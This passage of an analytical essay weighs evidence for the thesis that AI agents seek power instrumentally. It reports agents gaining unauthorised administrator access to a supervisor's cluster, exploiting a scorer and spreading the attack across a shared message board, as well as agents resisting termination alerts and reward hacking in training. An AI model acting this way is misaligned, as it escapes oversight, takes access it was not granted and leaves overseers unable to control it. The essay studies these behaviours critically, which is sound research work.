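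METR's inquiry also stopped at 13 July, and it didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. By 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Controlling a supervisor's machines is a bigger step towards escaping supervision than getting information about a scorer, even if the agents wanted that control for the same narrow reason.

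### Reading goals from behaviour

In Azarm and colleagues' study, a security alert sometimes told an agent to abandon its task, and quoted a code from the agent's original instructions to prove it was genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts. Its stated reason was that the alert had arrived as an ordinary user message, so an impostor might have copied the code. A careful human administrator might have refused too, although the refusals could also be an agent protecting its goal. The researchers scored them separately from power-seeking.

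The highest rate Azarm and colleagues found, 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also hard to interpret. That model often finished a task and began the next one on the list without waiting for instructions, and they think this confusion explains some of what the judge flagged. Claude Opus 4.6, threatened with termination, went back to repair tasks it had failed and said openly that it was doing so to stay above 70 per cent. Azarm and colleagues treat this as self-preservation, but people on probation do the same thing, and an agent that only wanted to do its job well might too.

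The written reasoning in METR's records is more direct evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a Hugging Face employee had concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and the article suggested that the models may not have thought of their work as cheating. The records count against the second claim, because agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". But written reasoning may not show everything that drives a model. METR also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR had no time to check the classification of motives in detail.

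Imitation is another possible explanation. Language models learn from human writing, which often describes employees cutting corners before a deadline and machines escaping from laboratories. The agents called themselves a swarm and a collective, and wrote about altruism and sacrifice, so they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story as much as calculating what would help them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues kept fictional roles out of their prompts, but they accept that a model may role-play without being prompted to. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. The researchers found clear signs of that suspicion in only 11 of 1,680 transcripts, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

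The 700 attackers also amount to far fewer than 700 independent observations, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model and they read the same messages. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never appeared on the message board. But of 533 agents already active there before the attack, over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

Large incidents can therefore happen even when controlled studies find low rates. If one agent in 1,000 would look for a forbidden way round an obstacle, a test with 168 runs per model would usually find no cases. Among 20,000 agents, about 20 would look for one, and a single agent that shared its discovery could lead hundreds of others to do the same. The studies tested agents one at a time, so they couldn't measure this spread.

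These agents also had no realistic prospect of near-absolute power, and Tarsney expects the thesis to be most predictive when agents have one. Their failure to seek dominance is therefore weak evidence about what agents with better odds would do. The same was true of people in the model of when seeking dominance is worthwhile.

### Instrumental reasoning or flawed training

On one reading, all this supports the thesis. The agents had no known evolved appetite for credentials or budget, yet they took them when they believed it would help, and did so more often when the normal way of finishing failed. In the office jobs, blocking the official route had the largest effect. In *SysAdmin*, the judge flagged 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1 per cent of those that took five or fewer. At OpenAI, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and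 those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The *SysAdmin* pattern is the weakest evidence of the three, since long tasks also gave Gemini more chances to become confused.

On the other reading, the incident shows only that OpenAI trained a model badly. In its technical report, the company blames reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend, together with persistence and unauthorised communication. During training, one agent had to set the time of a social media post, but the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. An agent rewarded for this many times may simply have formed a habit.

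These readings are partly compatible. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and if gaining unauthorised access earns reward in spreadsheet work, programming and security tests, then such access is useful for many different goals. A trained habit of seeking it would resemble the desire for resources that Pinker thinks evolution gave people.

A habit should fade once training stops rewarding it, but an agent that reasons from its goal could rediscover the same means even after its designers had trained the habit away. The drop from 17 shortcuts to 1 looks like the result of reasoning about usefulness, while the agents that collected credentials with no clear purpose seem to have acted more from habit. Habit and reasoning may both contribute, in proportions that vary between models, as one would expect if convergence depends on an AI system's psychology, as Turner came to think.

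OpenAI also reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of its public products. The experiments are preliminary, and the company has an interest in the result. If the findings are confirmed, the behaviour is far from inevitable, which is consistent with Omohundro's definition of a drive. A more telling experiment would train a model that had never been rewarded for unauthorised access, then give it difficult goals of many kinds and block the permitted routes. If the model still took what belonged to others whenever that would help, flawed rewards for taking access could not explain the behaviour.
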